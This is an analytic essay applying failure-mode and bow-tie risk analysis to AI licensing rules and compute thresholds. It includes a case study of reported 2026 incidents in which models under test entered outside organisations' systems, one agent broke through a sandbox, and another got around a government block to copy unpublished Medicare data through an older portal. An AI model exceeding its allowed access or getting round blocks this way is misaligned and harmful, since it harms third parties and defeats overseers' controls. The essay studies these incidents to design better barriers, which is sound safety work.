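An FMEA starts from a parts list. A governance regime has no parts list, so the analyst can instead list its functions, the jobs somebody must do for the regime to work. A full licensing regime for advanced AI has six functions. Officials must define which developers and models the rule covers, learn of each large training run, assess the model, decide whether to allow its release, enforce that decision, and update the rule as the technology changes.

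Most existing rules on advanced AI include only some of these functions. They require developers to report or publish information but do not require a permit for release. China comes closer to licensing. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for testing how well AI models predict the effects of policies, records thirteen firms that registered under China's rules on generative AI or launched only after a security clearance.

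Researchers have adapted FMEA to AI systems. Koessler and Schuett mention two examples, by Li and Chignell (2022) and by Raji and colleagues (2020), but left FMEA out of their own ten techniques because they excluded methods developed for hardware reliability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established hazard analysis has been applied comparatively little to the most capable general-purpose models. The worksheet below is an illustration, not an official assessment.

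### The laws that use compute thresholds

Lawmakers have practical reasons for starting with compute. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out that training compute roughly tracks a model's performance, that developers can estimate it before training, and that others can verify it afterwards. The largest runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. But Pistillo and colleagues treat the threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, and want lawmakers to provide a way to update it.

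| Rule | Compute test | Additional test | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the developer can contest the result | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training compute costing over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
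| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue over $500 million, for the strictest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, since amended) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones, and it works differently. A model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties, but its developer can contest this presumption. Illinois lawmakers have also paired a compute test with a revenue test.

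A revenue test protects small firms but rests on the assumption that they are less dangerous. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train a model as powerful as any on the market. California partly addresses this by imposing some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on every developer above the compute threshold. It requires the full safety framework only from those with high revenue.

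### The worksheet

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define who is covered | A developer reaches a dangerous capability below the threshold | Nobody outside the company has to examine the model | Models below the line match the test results of models above it | Add a capability test and a power to designate single models |
| | A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one | The small model gains much of the ability and none of the duties | Small models improve suddenly | Cover such models by name |
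| | Harmless models cross the threshold | Staff spend their time on routine filings | Hardly any filing leads to further questions | Raise the threshold or allow exemptions |
| Learn of a training run | The developer trains abroad | No report arrives | A company releases large models but reports no large runs | Make cloud providers identify customers; exchange reports with other states |
| | The developer divides the run | Each part stays below the threshold | Several runs end just short of it | Add up all the compute that goes into one model |
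| | The developer miscounts or lies | The report is late or the figure too low | The figure does not fit the company's chips or power use | Obtain the cloud provider's records directly |
| Assess the model | Assessors give the model too little time or too few tools | They miss a dangerous ability | Users get better results than the assessors did | Test with generous compute and repeat the tests after release |
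| | The developer chooses its own tests | The results look safer than the model is | Outside testers get different results | Independent audit |
| Decide | The office takes too long | Useful models wait, or developers stop waiting | A growing backlog | More staff and fixed deadlines |
| | The office approves everything | The licence becomes a formality | Years without a refusal | Written criteria and published reasons |
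| Enforce | The office learns of a danger but cannot order a halt | The model stays in use | Repeated reports about the same model | Attach a power to suspend to the duty to report |
| | The developer has already published the model's weights | An order to withdraw it has no effect | Copies on other websites | Decide before publication |
| Update the rule | Nobody revises the threshold | The rule covers the wrong models | Filings rise, or capable models appear below the line | Scheduled reviews and a quick procedure |
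| | A new government withdraws the rule | Reports stop | The duty rests on an executive order | Put the duty in a statute |

Some of these failures are administrative and could occur in any licensing office. The failures in defining who is covered, learning of a training run and updating the rule are more specific to AI, because they depend on how developers build and use models.

### Capability without the compute

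A compute threshold is useful only while training compute tracks what models can do. Better algorithms weaken this link by letting developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. Suppose that legislators set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the amount a dangerous ability requires at the time, and that better algorithms halve this requirement every year. After about three years and four months, a developer can produce the ability with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

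The rate of halving is an assumption, but costs have certainly fallen. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article published by the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a simple image classifier. Training one to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021, because computing became cheaper and algorithms improved.

*Beyond the Threshold*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this problem "efficiency substitution". Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 whose developers made up for limited compute with clever algorithm design. The essay lists this among the weaknesses that no change of threshold can fix. That claim is a little too strong, since a lower threshold would cover an efficient model again, though it would also cover many less efficient models that use the same amount of compute.

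A more capable model can be trained with less compute than a weaker one. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. For GPT-5, OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason through problems. Both models were probably above the European threshold, so neither would have escaped the AI Act, but a regulator who gave the most attention to the largest training run would have focused on the weaker model.

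Distillation is another way to separate ability from compute. A developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a smaller model to imitate the answers. The smaller model's training run may be modest because it builds on the large model's training, so officials who count only the operations in that run miss most of the compute behind the result. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, included models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This closes part of the gap, but officials would still have to learn that the developer had used distillation, which is difficult if the developer took the answers from a competitor's public service without permission.

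Developers and users can also use compute after training. Many recent models reason at length before answering and tend to do better with more time. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, half the American threshold. An operator who allows it a hundred times as much reasoning per question may get results that would otherwise require a larger model, while the training figure stays the same. The operator may be a customer who does this a year after release, so even an honest report on the training run gives no warning. Assessors can reduce the problem by giving the model far more time and better tools than the average user would, though this makes every assessment more expensive.

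A compute threshold can miss harms that require little compute. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that bias, disinformation and misuse often arise in models far below the thresholds, and that a small system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one confined to a laboratory. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the law's purpose. A threshold meant to find models that could help someone build a weapon does not fail because a hiring program discriminates, but a government that relied on it for both purposes would have a serious gap. Executive Order 14110 addressed a narrower version of the problem by setting the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend that policymakers also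 use constraints elsewhere in the AI ecosystem, so that less depends on rules for the model itself.

### Training runs that the regulator never sees

Even a well-set threshold fails if officials don't know about a training run. Le and colleagues consider a rule that requires domestic cloud companies to report large runs. If a developer rents computers from a foreign provider, which has no duty to report, the regulating country has no record of the run. They classify this as a failure of coverage rather than enforcement, since officials cannot punish what they don't know about. Heavier domestic penalties would therefore do little, because they affect only companies the rule already covers. Le and colleagues recommend that states report to one another, and that cloud providers identify their customers so that the duty still applies when a developer uses computers abroad. Tech Policy Press adds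 that the threshold itself may encourage companies to move their computing to countries with weaker rules.

A developer could also stay in the country and divide the training between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and an affiliate continues the training with another 2 × 10²⁵. Each company's share is below the American thresholds, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ is above them. The AI Act therefore refers to the cumulative compute used in training, and SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning and other material changes to the model.

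Adding up the compute is harder when unrelated companies carry out the stages, as when one firm publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and another develops the model further. Under a separate test in SB 1047, a developer that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on the duties that came with it. This test makes clear who is responsible, but it also creates a second threshold for developers to stay below.

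A developer may report the wrong figure for its training compute. The remedy is direct reporting, as in Leveson's design for Ontario's water system. If cloud providers send their records directly to the regulator, a developer cannot misreport a run without the provider's help. This is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because it is then its own provider. An inspector would need other evidence, such as chip purchases or electricity use.

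### Thresholds that nobody revises in time

The United States has tried to regulate computers by their power before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers, which could help other countries design missiles and nuclear weapons. The Institute for Law & AI article describes how officials defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could perform per second, in millions:

| Year | Threshold (millions of theoretical operations per second) |
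|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

Officials raised the threshold more than 400-fold in nine years because ordinary computers kept reaching it. By the late 1990s, buyers could also link many cheap machines into a cluster more powerful than most supercomputers, which no limit on single machines could prevent. The measure stayed in force until 2006. According to the article, this was nearly seven years after it had lost any meaningful connection to the purpose of the controls.

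The comparison is imperfect because the export rules measured a machine's speed, whereas the AI laws measure the total computation in a training run, so linking machines together does not evade the AI laws. But both kinds of threshold become less effective as computing gets cheaper. More companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold with ordinary models, while better algorithms allow dangerous models to stay below it. The article concludes that a compute threshold will soon be both too broad and too narrow.

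Raising the threshold catches fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite. This conflict is easy to miss in an FMEA worksheet because each failure mode has its own row and remedy. "Raise the threshold" looks sensible in the row for harmless models that cross it, but it worsens the failure listed two rows above. A team using FMEA for rules would need to check each remedy against every other row, which the standard procedure does not require.

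The cost test in SB 1047 would have offset part of the drift. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $120 million today will cost $60 million in two years and fall below the $100 million threshold. Officials would receive fewer routine filings, but they would also miss a model exactly as capable as one they had examined two years earlier.

How quickly officials can revise a rule depends on who has the power to change it. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. American officials can move faster when they control the rule themselves. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia adapted two of its chips to fit the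 limits and kept selling. The Institute for Law & AI article recounts that the department announced a rule covering the adapted chips in October 2023 and put it into effect within a week. By then, Nvidia had had about a year to sell them.

### Assessment without power, and power that lapses

A requirement to test models can fail in different ways depending on how legislators write it. Le and colleagues examine three versions of one such requirement. If developers test only once, before release, they will miss any abilities the model gains later through fine-tuning or added tools. If developers run the tests themselves without an audit, they can choose tests that their models pass. If the requirement binds only domestic developers, a foreign one can release an untested model. The remedies are, respectively, repeated testing, independent audits and wider coverage, and each does little to fix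 the other two problems. An FMEA row that listed only "assessment fails" would be too vague to help an analyst identify these remedies.

Officials may also discover a danger and be unable to act on it. In another of Le and colleagues' examples, developers must report serious incidents to a public authority, but the authority has no power to order a pause. A developer can file a report, leave the harmful system running, and still comply with the law. More detailed forms and a lower reporting threshold would give officials more information but not the power to act on it.

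A company cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. If it offers the model only through its own website, it can switch the model off, but once the weights are published, other people can copy them and run the model on their own machines. An order to the company does not affect those copies. Officials can intervene only before publication, so they cannot correct an error in assessment later.

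The American reporting duty failed more simply, because a new president revoked it. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report, and applied the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the meantime. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months later. An analyst who concentrated on the technical weaknesses of compute thresholds, such as loopholes and improvements in algorithms, could have written an accurate worksheet that omitted revocation.

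A statute is harder to withdraw than an executive order, but harder to pass. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Le and colleagues used a language model to simulate politicians, companies and voters. In their simulation, a licence for frontier training had an 8 per cent chance of adoption in ordinary conditions and an 82 per cent chance after a major AI incident. They say that these are not empirical predictions, and the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern is plausible. It suggests that some governments would write a licensing law in a hurry after an accident.

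### Comparing the worksheet with other lists of failures

Le and colleagues use a codebook that sorts governance failures into seven "pathways". They developed it for an earlier project from 57 cases, including AI policies and older events such as the Fukushima accident and the 2008 financial crisis. Comparing it with the worksheet is a useful test because the codebook starts from how past controls failed, while the worksheet starts from the functions of a licensing office.

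| Pathway | Meaning | Nearest entry in the worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign free-riding | The most important actor is outside the jurisdiction | Training abroad |
| Enforcement gap | People can see the problem, but nobody has authority to act, or the authority is withdrawn | No power to order a halt; withdrawn rule |
| Governance lag | The danger changes faster than the institution responds | Slow decisions; unrevised threshold |
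| Open-weight proliferation | A capability becomes public and nobody can recall it | Weights already published |
| Capability leakage | An actor covered by the rule loses control of a capability, for instance through theft | Only distillation without the owner's consent |
| Rivalry acceleration | Competitors cannot verify one another's restraint, so each speeds up | None |
| Systemic dependency | Many users rely on one component and have no fallback | None |

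The worksheet's most important omission is theft. A regulator could license a model correctly, enforce every condition and still fail to prevent harm because someone stole the weights. The worksheet has no row for this because "keep the model secure" was not among the six functions. Adding that function would fix the omission, but nothing in the FMEA procedure would prompt an analyst to add it. Rivalry and dependency are missing because they arise from the behaviour of many companies or countries at once, and a worksheet for a single licensing office has no natural place for them.

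The codebook has gaps too. It has no pathway for a rule that burdens harmless models, because it covers only failures that leave a danger uncontrolled. Le and colleagues also classify the revocation of Executive Order 14110, which ended the American reporting duty, as an enforcement gap. They define an enforcement gap as a visible violation that nobody has the authority to punish. The revocation did remove the authority, but it fits the rest of the definition badly, because without the duty there was nothing to violate, and without the reports a violation would not have been visible.

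The codebook is more reliable for naming a type of failure than for choosing a remedy. Le and colleagues compared its labels with labels they derived by fixed rules from 26 reports in the AI Incident Database. The codebook's first choice of pathway matched in 46 per cent of cases, and one of its first two choices matched in 77 per cent. The "bottleneck", the particular weakness that someone would have to repair, matched in only about 19 per cent. When they allowed the answer "other", just 7 of the 26 incidents fitted any pathway, because most were faults in products rather than failures of governance. Their own bottleneck labels agreed with official inquiries in four of the eight cases where an inquiry had identified the cause. The samples are small, but these results are a reason to use the seven pathways as prompts for finding missing rows and to work out the remedies separately.

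Lawyers have a broader concept for some of the same failures. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines misspecification as a legal rule's unsuccessful reliance on a proxy, which is something easy to measure that stands in for the rule's real purpose. Its standard example is a sign that bans vehicles from a park. The ban is too broad if its purpose is to keep out diesel fumes, because it also excludes vehicles without diesel engines. It is too narrow if the purpose is to prevent loud music, because people can carry speakers. A compute threshold is a similar proxy for the danger a model poses.

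An imperfect proxy can still be worth using. The article borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who observed that drivers and police find a speed limit of 55 easier to apply than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. The same argument supports a compute threshold, since a duty to report "dangerous models" would leave each developer to decide whether its own models are dangerous. A regulator has to decide how much error to tolerate in exchange for a clear rule.

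Misspecification covers the worksheet's rows on efficient, distilled and harmless models, and the row on an unrevised threshold. It also identifies their shared cause, the use of compute as a proxy for danger, which the separate rows leave out. The article therefore suggests that legislators require regular reviews, give an agency the power to make quick changes, and state the purpose in the law itself, which helps courts interpret an outdated definition. It acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Misspecification does not account for failures caused by a false report, an understaffed office or a missing power to order a halt, which can occur even when the rule describes exactly the right models.

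### Why the ranking misleads

The next step in a standard FMEA is to rate each failure mode and multiply the ratings. Here are two rows from the worksheet, with ratings invented for the illustration:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection difficulty | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office learns of a danger but cannot order a halt | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| Harmless models cross the threshold | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |

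By this ranking, the regulator should deal with unnecessary paperwork before it obtains the power to stop a dangerous model. The formula produces this result because moderate ratings for the other two factors can outweigh a high rating for severity. A failure with severity 3, occurrence 3 and detection difficulty 9 would score 81, the same as the dangerous model that nobody can stop.

The underlying mistake is to treat ordinal ratings, which show only order, as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and multiplying the ratings assumes that it is. The scores also look more precise than they are, because the thousand possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products.

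An equally reasonable reading of the scales reverses the ranking. Suppose the team intends each extra point to mean twice as severe, twice as frequent or twice as hard to detect. Multiplying the underlying quantities then means adding the ratings, just as multiplying powers of two means adding their exponents. The missing power to order a halt now gets 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 and the harmless models get 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, so the more serious failure ranks first even though the regime hasn't changed. The ranking also reverses if the team keeps multiplying the ratings but one member persuades the others to raise the occurrence of the first failure from 3 to 4, because its product then rises from 81 to 108.

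Le and colleagues face a similar difficulty. To judge whether a policy closes a pathway, they multiply six ratings:

closure = relevance × actor coverage × verification × enforcement × timeliness × containment

If any factor is close to zero, the product is too, and the pathway remains open. The formula suits its purpose better than the risk priority number does, because a rule without enforcement may achieve almost nothing, however high its other five ratings are. They also state that the result is not a probability. To check whether it depended on multiplication, they combined the ratings in two other ways, and both identified the same weakest factor in all seven of their scenarios. An FMEA team could run the same check by adding the ratings as well as multiplying them, and the two rows above would fail it.

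Engineers usually handle these problems in one of two ways. The first is to rank failures by severity and use the other ratings only to break ties. The missing power to order a halt then comes first, whatever its other ratings. The second way is to use an action priority table, which American and German carmakers adopted in a joint handbook in 2019 to replace the risk priority number. The team looks up each combination of ratings in the table to find whether its priority is high, medium or low. The table gives the most weight to severity and involves no multiplication. It still depends on the judgement of the people who drew it up, but their choices are visible, and others can dispute them entry by entry. A regulator would need its own table, since the existing one reflects what carmakers consider urgent.

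Neither reply settles how to rate severity, which is harder for a licensing regime than for a car. Almost any failure in the worksheet can end in catastrophe if enough else goes wrong. Even a backlog in the licensing office could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without waiting for a licence. If the team rates every failure by its worst possible outcome, most rows get a 9 or a 10, and severity no longer separates them. If it rates each failure on the assumption that the rest of the regime works, the missing power to order a halt may look harmless, because the assessors would have stopped the dangerous model before its release. The same choice moved the seized relief valve on the hot-water tank from first place to fifth. The team has to choose one convention, write it down and apply it to every row before comparing the results.

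## Which barriers prevent or limit an AI incident, and are they independent?

A bow-tie diagram makes it easier to check how many safeguards stand between a cause and an accident, and whether one mistake could disable several of them. An FMEA worksheet shows neither. The top event here is a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during training or testing. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all did this in 2026, so the analyst can compare the diagram with real cases.

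### What happened in 2026

All four developers had incidents in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular, an Israeli company that measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. Its tests used a closed environment with fictional companies as targets. A set-up error left the environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation cut off from the outside. Several models entered the systems of real organisations, apparently taking them for part of the exercise. At both OpenAI and Google, a fictional target happened to have the same name as a real organisation.

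The dates below come from Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026) and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing*.

| Developer | Outside systems entered | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic announced it on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs |
| OpenAI | One website | OpenAI announced it on 4 August |
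| Meta | One online service | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google confirmed press reports in September |

Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular has since said these were all one issue and that it told the developers in late July. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in early August Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Google's case became public six weeks later. According to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, Google had made sure the three companies knew but saw no need for a public announcement because its model had done no damage.

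In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he says that the models did not subvert any safeguards and that his company fixed the problem the same day. Google's incidents took place in May and Google heard about them in late July, so a same-day fix is hard to reconcile with the dates unless he means the day Irregular noticed the problem. He has published few technical details.

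OpenAI also had incidents with other causes. In July its models used a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In mid-June the authorities' systems blocked an agent researching Australian spending on medicines from accessing some data. The agent then got into an older government portal and copied unpublished Medicare statistics and internal files. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the data were aggregates without personal information, and the portal was one of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents entered.

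### What counts as a barrier

A barrier must be able to stop the path by itself. Chemical and oil companies also require it to be independent, so that neither the original cause nor another barrier's failure disables it, and auditable, so that someone can confirm it would work when needed.

The relief valve on the hot-water tank counts as a barrier because it releases steam. A yearly inspection of the valve doesn't release steam, so it isn't a barrier, but without inspections the valve might seize unnoticed. Koessler and Schuett give activities that keep controls working their own place in the diagram, and include procedures, checklists, guidelines, training and audits among them. The tables below label these "support". The grades are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably dispute some of them.

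### Before the incident

The left side of the diagram shows three causes, each with an example from 2026. Someone can connect the test environment to the internet by mistake, as happened at Irregular. A model can break out of an environment that is working as intended, as in the Hugging Face case. A model that has internet access for its task can also do more than it is allowed to, as with the Medicare portal.

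| Measure | Stops the path alone? | Independent? | Auditable? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the test environment | Yes, unless the model can break out | Not between developers that share a contractor | Yes, by trying to get out before the test | Barrier |
| Connection check by the developer, who can refuse to start | Yes, against a mistaken connection | Yes, if the contractor plays no part in it | Yes | Barrier |
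| Competent evaluator | No, works through the isolation | No | Partly | Support |
| The model's own restraint | Sometimes | No, depends on its instructions | Poorly | Support |
| Training gate: no run starts without approval | Yes, for the runs it blocks | Only if the approvers have their own evidence | Yes | Barrier, if approvers do refuse |
| Release gate: no release without approval | No, it comes after the test | Depends on the approvers | Yes | No effect on this event |
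| Security of the outside organisation | Yes, if good enough | Yes | Not by the developer | Outside the developer's control |

Isolation is the strongest barrier on this side, and the 2026 cases show two ways it can fail. Irregular's tests lacked it, and in the Hugging Face case the models got through it. A diagram drawn before the tests would have shown isolation as a barrier in both cases. Staff can check for an open connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. It is harder to find out whether a model can break out, because that is partly what the test is supposed to measure.

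The error at Irregular removed both the isolation and much of a second safeguard, the model's own restraint. A developer may train its model to leave other people's systems alone, but that training has little effect when the model's instructions describe every target as fictional. Google says its model stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real. If so, its restraint limited the harm after the top event but did not prevent the access.

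Evaluator competence fails the test for a different reason. Developers hire a specialist to set up the isolation properly, so the specialist's skill and the isolation should count as one barrier, just as the tank's sensor and gas valve do. A second barrier would be a check by the developer's own staff, with the power to refuse to start. That requires the developer to accept responsibility for a system it did not build. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. Of these, 15 described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their role.

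Each of the four developers had its own staff and safety policy, but their safeguards also shared a weakness, because in these tests they all relied on isolation that Irregular set up. This is a common-cause failure, so multiplying the developers' separate chances of an incident would give a meaninglessly small number. If each developer had drawn its own bow-tie, isolation would have appeared once on each diagram, and only someone comparing all four would have noticed that the same contractor was on all of them.

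Constantin argues that one faulty test environment shows a problem with supplier management, whereas four separate losses of control would have shown what models can do. That is a fair correction to the early coverage, but both explanations can be true. The models still had to be capable enough to enter real systems once they were connected, and the break-out that led to Hugging Face did not depend on Irregular's mistake.

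Fixing one contractor's set-up does little to make tests elsewhere safer. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, during an evaluation that involved another company, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. If the top event is defined strictly, these were near misses, and a bow-tie has no standard place to record them. They are still useful evidence because they show how often a path reaches the last barrier.

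Much of AI governance relies on a release gate, which comes too late to prevent this event. The incidents happened in training or during the dangerous-capability tests that developers run to decide whether a model is safe to release. If a government required more testing before release, it would create more occasions for the same accident unless it also set rules for how testers isolate the models. A training gate comes early enough, but the approvers need their own evidence. If they rely on the contractor's statement that the environment is closed, they will approve the run even if the statement is wrong.

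Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have also argued that the best way to measure some models' hacking ability may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Developers who follow this advice will deliberately give up complete isolation and will have to rely on monitoring for much of the protection it would have provided.

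### After the incident

On the right side of the bow-tie, the model may keep copying data or start causing damage. The outside organisation may not know, so it cannot repair the weakness or warn the people affected. The same fault may also cause further incidents, at the same developer or at others.

| Measure | Stops the path alone? | Independent? | Auditable? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring with an automatic stop | Yes, against further intrusion | Only if the monitor does not share the model's faults | Yes, with staged incidents | Barrier |
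| Alarm, or a later review of logs | No, somebody has to act | As above | Yes | Part of a barrier |
| Notice to victims and governments | No, someone must first detect the incident, and the recipient must act | No | Yes, from the dates | Part of a barrier |
| Pause in training | Only against further incidents in the same training | No, the developer decides | Partly | Weak barrier |
| Outside investigation | No | Partly, since the developer grants access | Yes, if the investigators publish | Support |

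The Medicare case shows why notification depends on detection. The intrusion began in mid-June, OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training, and it told the Australian government on 10 September. A law requiring immediate notice could have removed the 30 days between discovery and notification, but only better monitoring could have shortened the eight weeks before discovery.

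Notice is also useless until it reaches someone who can act on it. OpenAI wrote to a general address for researchers reporting security flaws, which staff reportedly check once a day. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that several more days passed before the message reached Australia's cyber security centre. A minister heard next, and then the prime minister. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too. Detection, the company's notice and the government's response therefore form one barrier, and all three have to work.

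OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Staff now monitor models live during tests, and an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon credited this with letting OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. That was much faster than in the Medicare case, but the agent had still got in. An alarm also needs someone who will stop the model. So far, the main evidence that the arrangement works is the company's own account.

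Reviewing logs afterwards is slower but covers more activity. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and, according to its head of safeguards, found no similar cases involving Australian sites. A review can show whom to notify, but it cannot stop an intrusion that ended weeks earlier.

Independence is a particular problem when the monitor is an AI model. Lee and colleagues had 35 developers each draw a bow-tie for a risk their team had tried to reduce. Fourteen described checks on whether an agent had completed its task correctly, and some used a second model for this. Seventeen worried that controls were inconsistent, since many ran on the same kind of technology as the agent. One said that "you are introducing another point of failure". All the interviewees worked for IBM and had experience with such risks, so the proportions may not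 hold elsewhere, but the concern is sound. If the same trick or misleading instruction can fool both models, the second adds less protection than the diagram suggests. A control that cuts the connection whenever traffic falls outside an approved list is cruder, but it is easier to defend as independent.

A pause cannot recover data that a model has already copied, but it can prevent a repeat while engineers look for the cause. OpenAI halted some model training for two weeks in August. In September, days after the Australian intrusions became public, it postponed the release of a new model, citing safety concerns. The company made both decisions itself, using its own information. A pause at one developer does not stop the others, which matters if they share the faulty contractor.

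### Policies, accords and pledges

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Even the old pledge would have failed the barrier test. It could take effect only once Anthropic judged its own safeguards inadequate, so it depended on the company it was meant to restrain. Anthropic could also cancel it by editing a document, and eventually did. Outsiders could audit the wording, but hardly the private decisions behind it. The pledge did give employees and critics a promise to hold the company to, which they lost when it was removed. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for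 AI companies to slow down together. A joint slowdown would not require any one company to fall behind, but it would need a way to check that the others had slowed down too.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump in September, is voluntary and also counts as support, but it has had some effect. In November OpenAI named four outside assessors and linked the arrangement to its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly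 for OpenAI's researchers.

This work could make real barriers more reliable, especially if Apollo finds a fault in the monitoring before a model does. But ITPro mentions only the assessors' access and published reports, not any power to stop a run. On that description, they would have to persuade OpenAI to act, which makes them more like inspectors of a barrier than a barrier themselves.

Laws fail the same test because they cannot disconnect a computer. In November the Australian government accepted the 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare intrusion. They include compulsory incident reporting within set deadlines and a criminal offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The government has so far promised only to consider changing the criminal law, and its announcement gave no deadlines or penalties. A planned regulator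 would evaluate models and could impose sanctions, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Until the legislation passes, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

California instead sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The lawsuit may lead OpenAI to strengthen its barriers, but it cannot interrupt an intrusion.

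If a law, a pledge and an accord all count as support, the process-industry test does not capture a difference that is important in governance. A company can delete its own pledge, but only a legislature or a court can remove a statutory duty. An analyst who uses bow-ties for institutions should therefore apply the three tests and also ask who can withdraw the measure and how quickly.

### Bow-ties that researchers have published

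Several longer surveys include short bow-ties for AI, among them Touzet and colleagues' review of risk modelling (December 2025) and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024). The examples below are all brief illustrations from such surveys, but applying the barrier test to them shows errors that a company could easily copy.

| Source | Top event | Preventive measures | Mitigating measures |
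|---|---|---|---|
| Touzet and colleagues | People lose effective control of a powerful AI agent | Red teaming, limited compute, interpretability tools | International shutdown protocols, human oversight, incident response plans |
| Koessler and Schuett | A model copies itself during or just after training | Access barriers for the model and for people | Access barriers, automatic detection of copies, incident response plans |
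| Koessler and Schuett | Users evade the limits on a model's public interface | Authentication, limits on addresses and devices | Automatic alerts, human review, suspension of accounts |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | A model explains how to make bioweapons | Filtering of training data, red teaming | Identity checks on customers, censoring of outputs |

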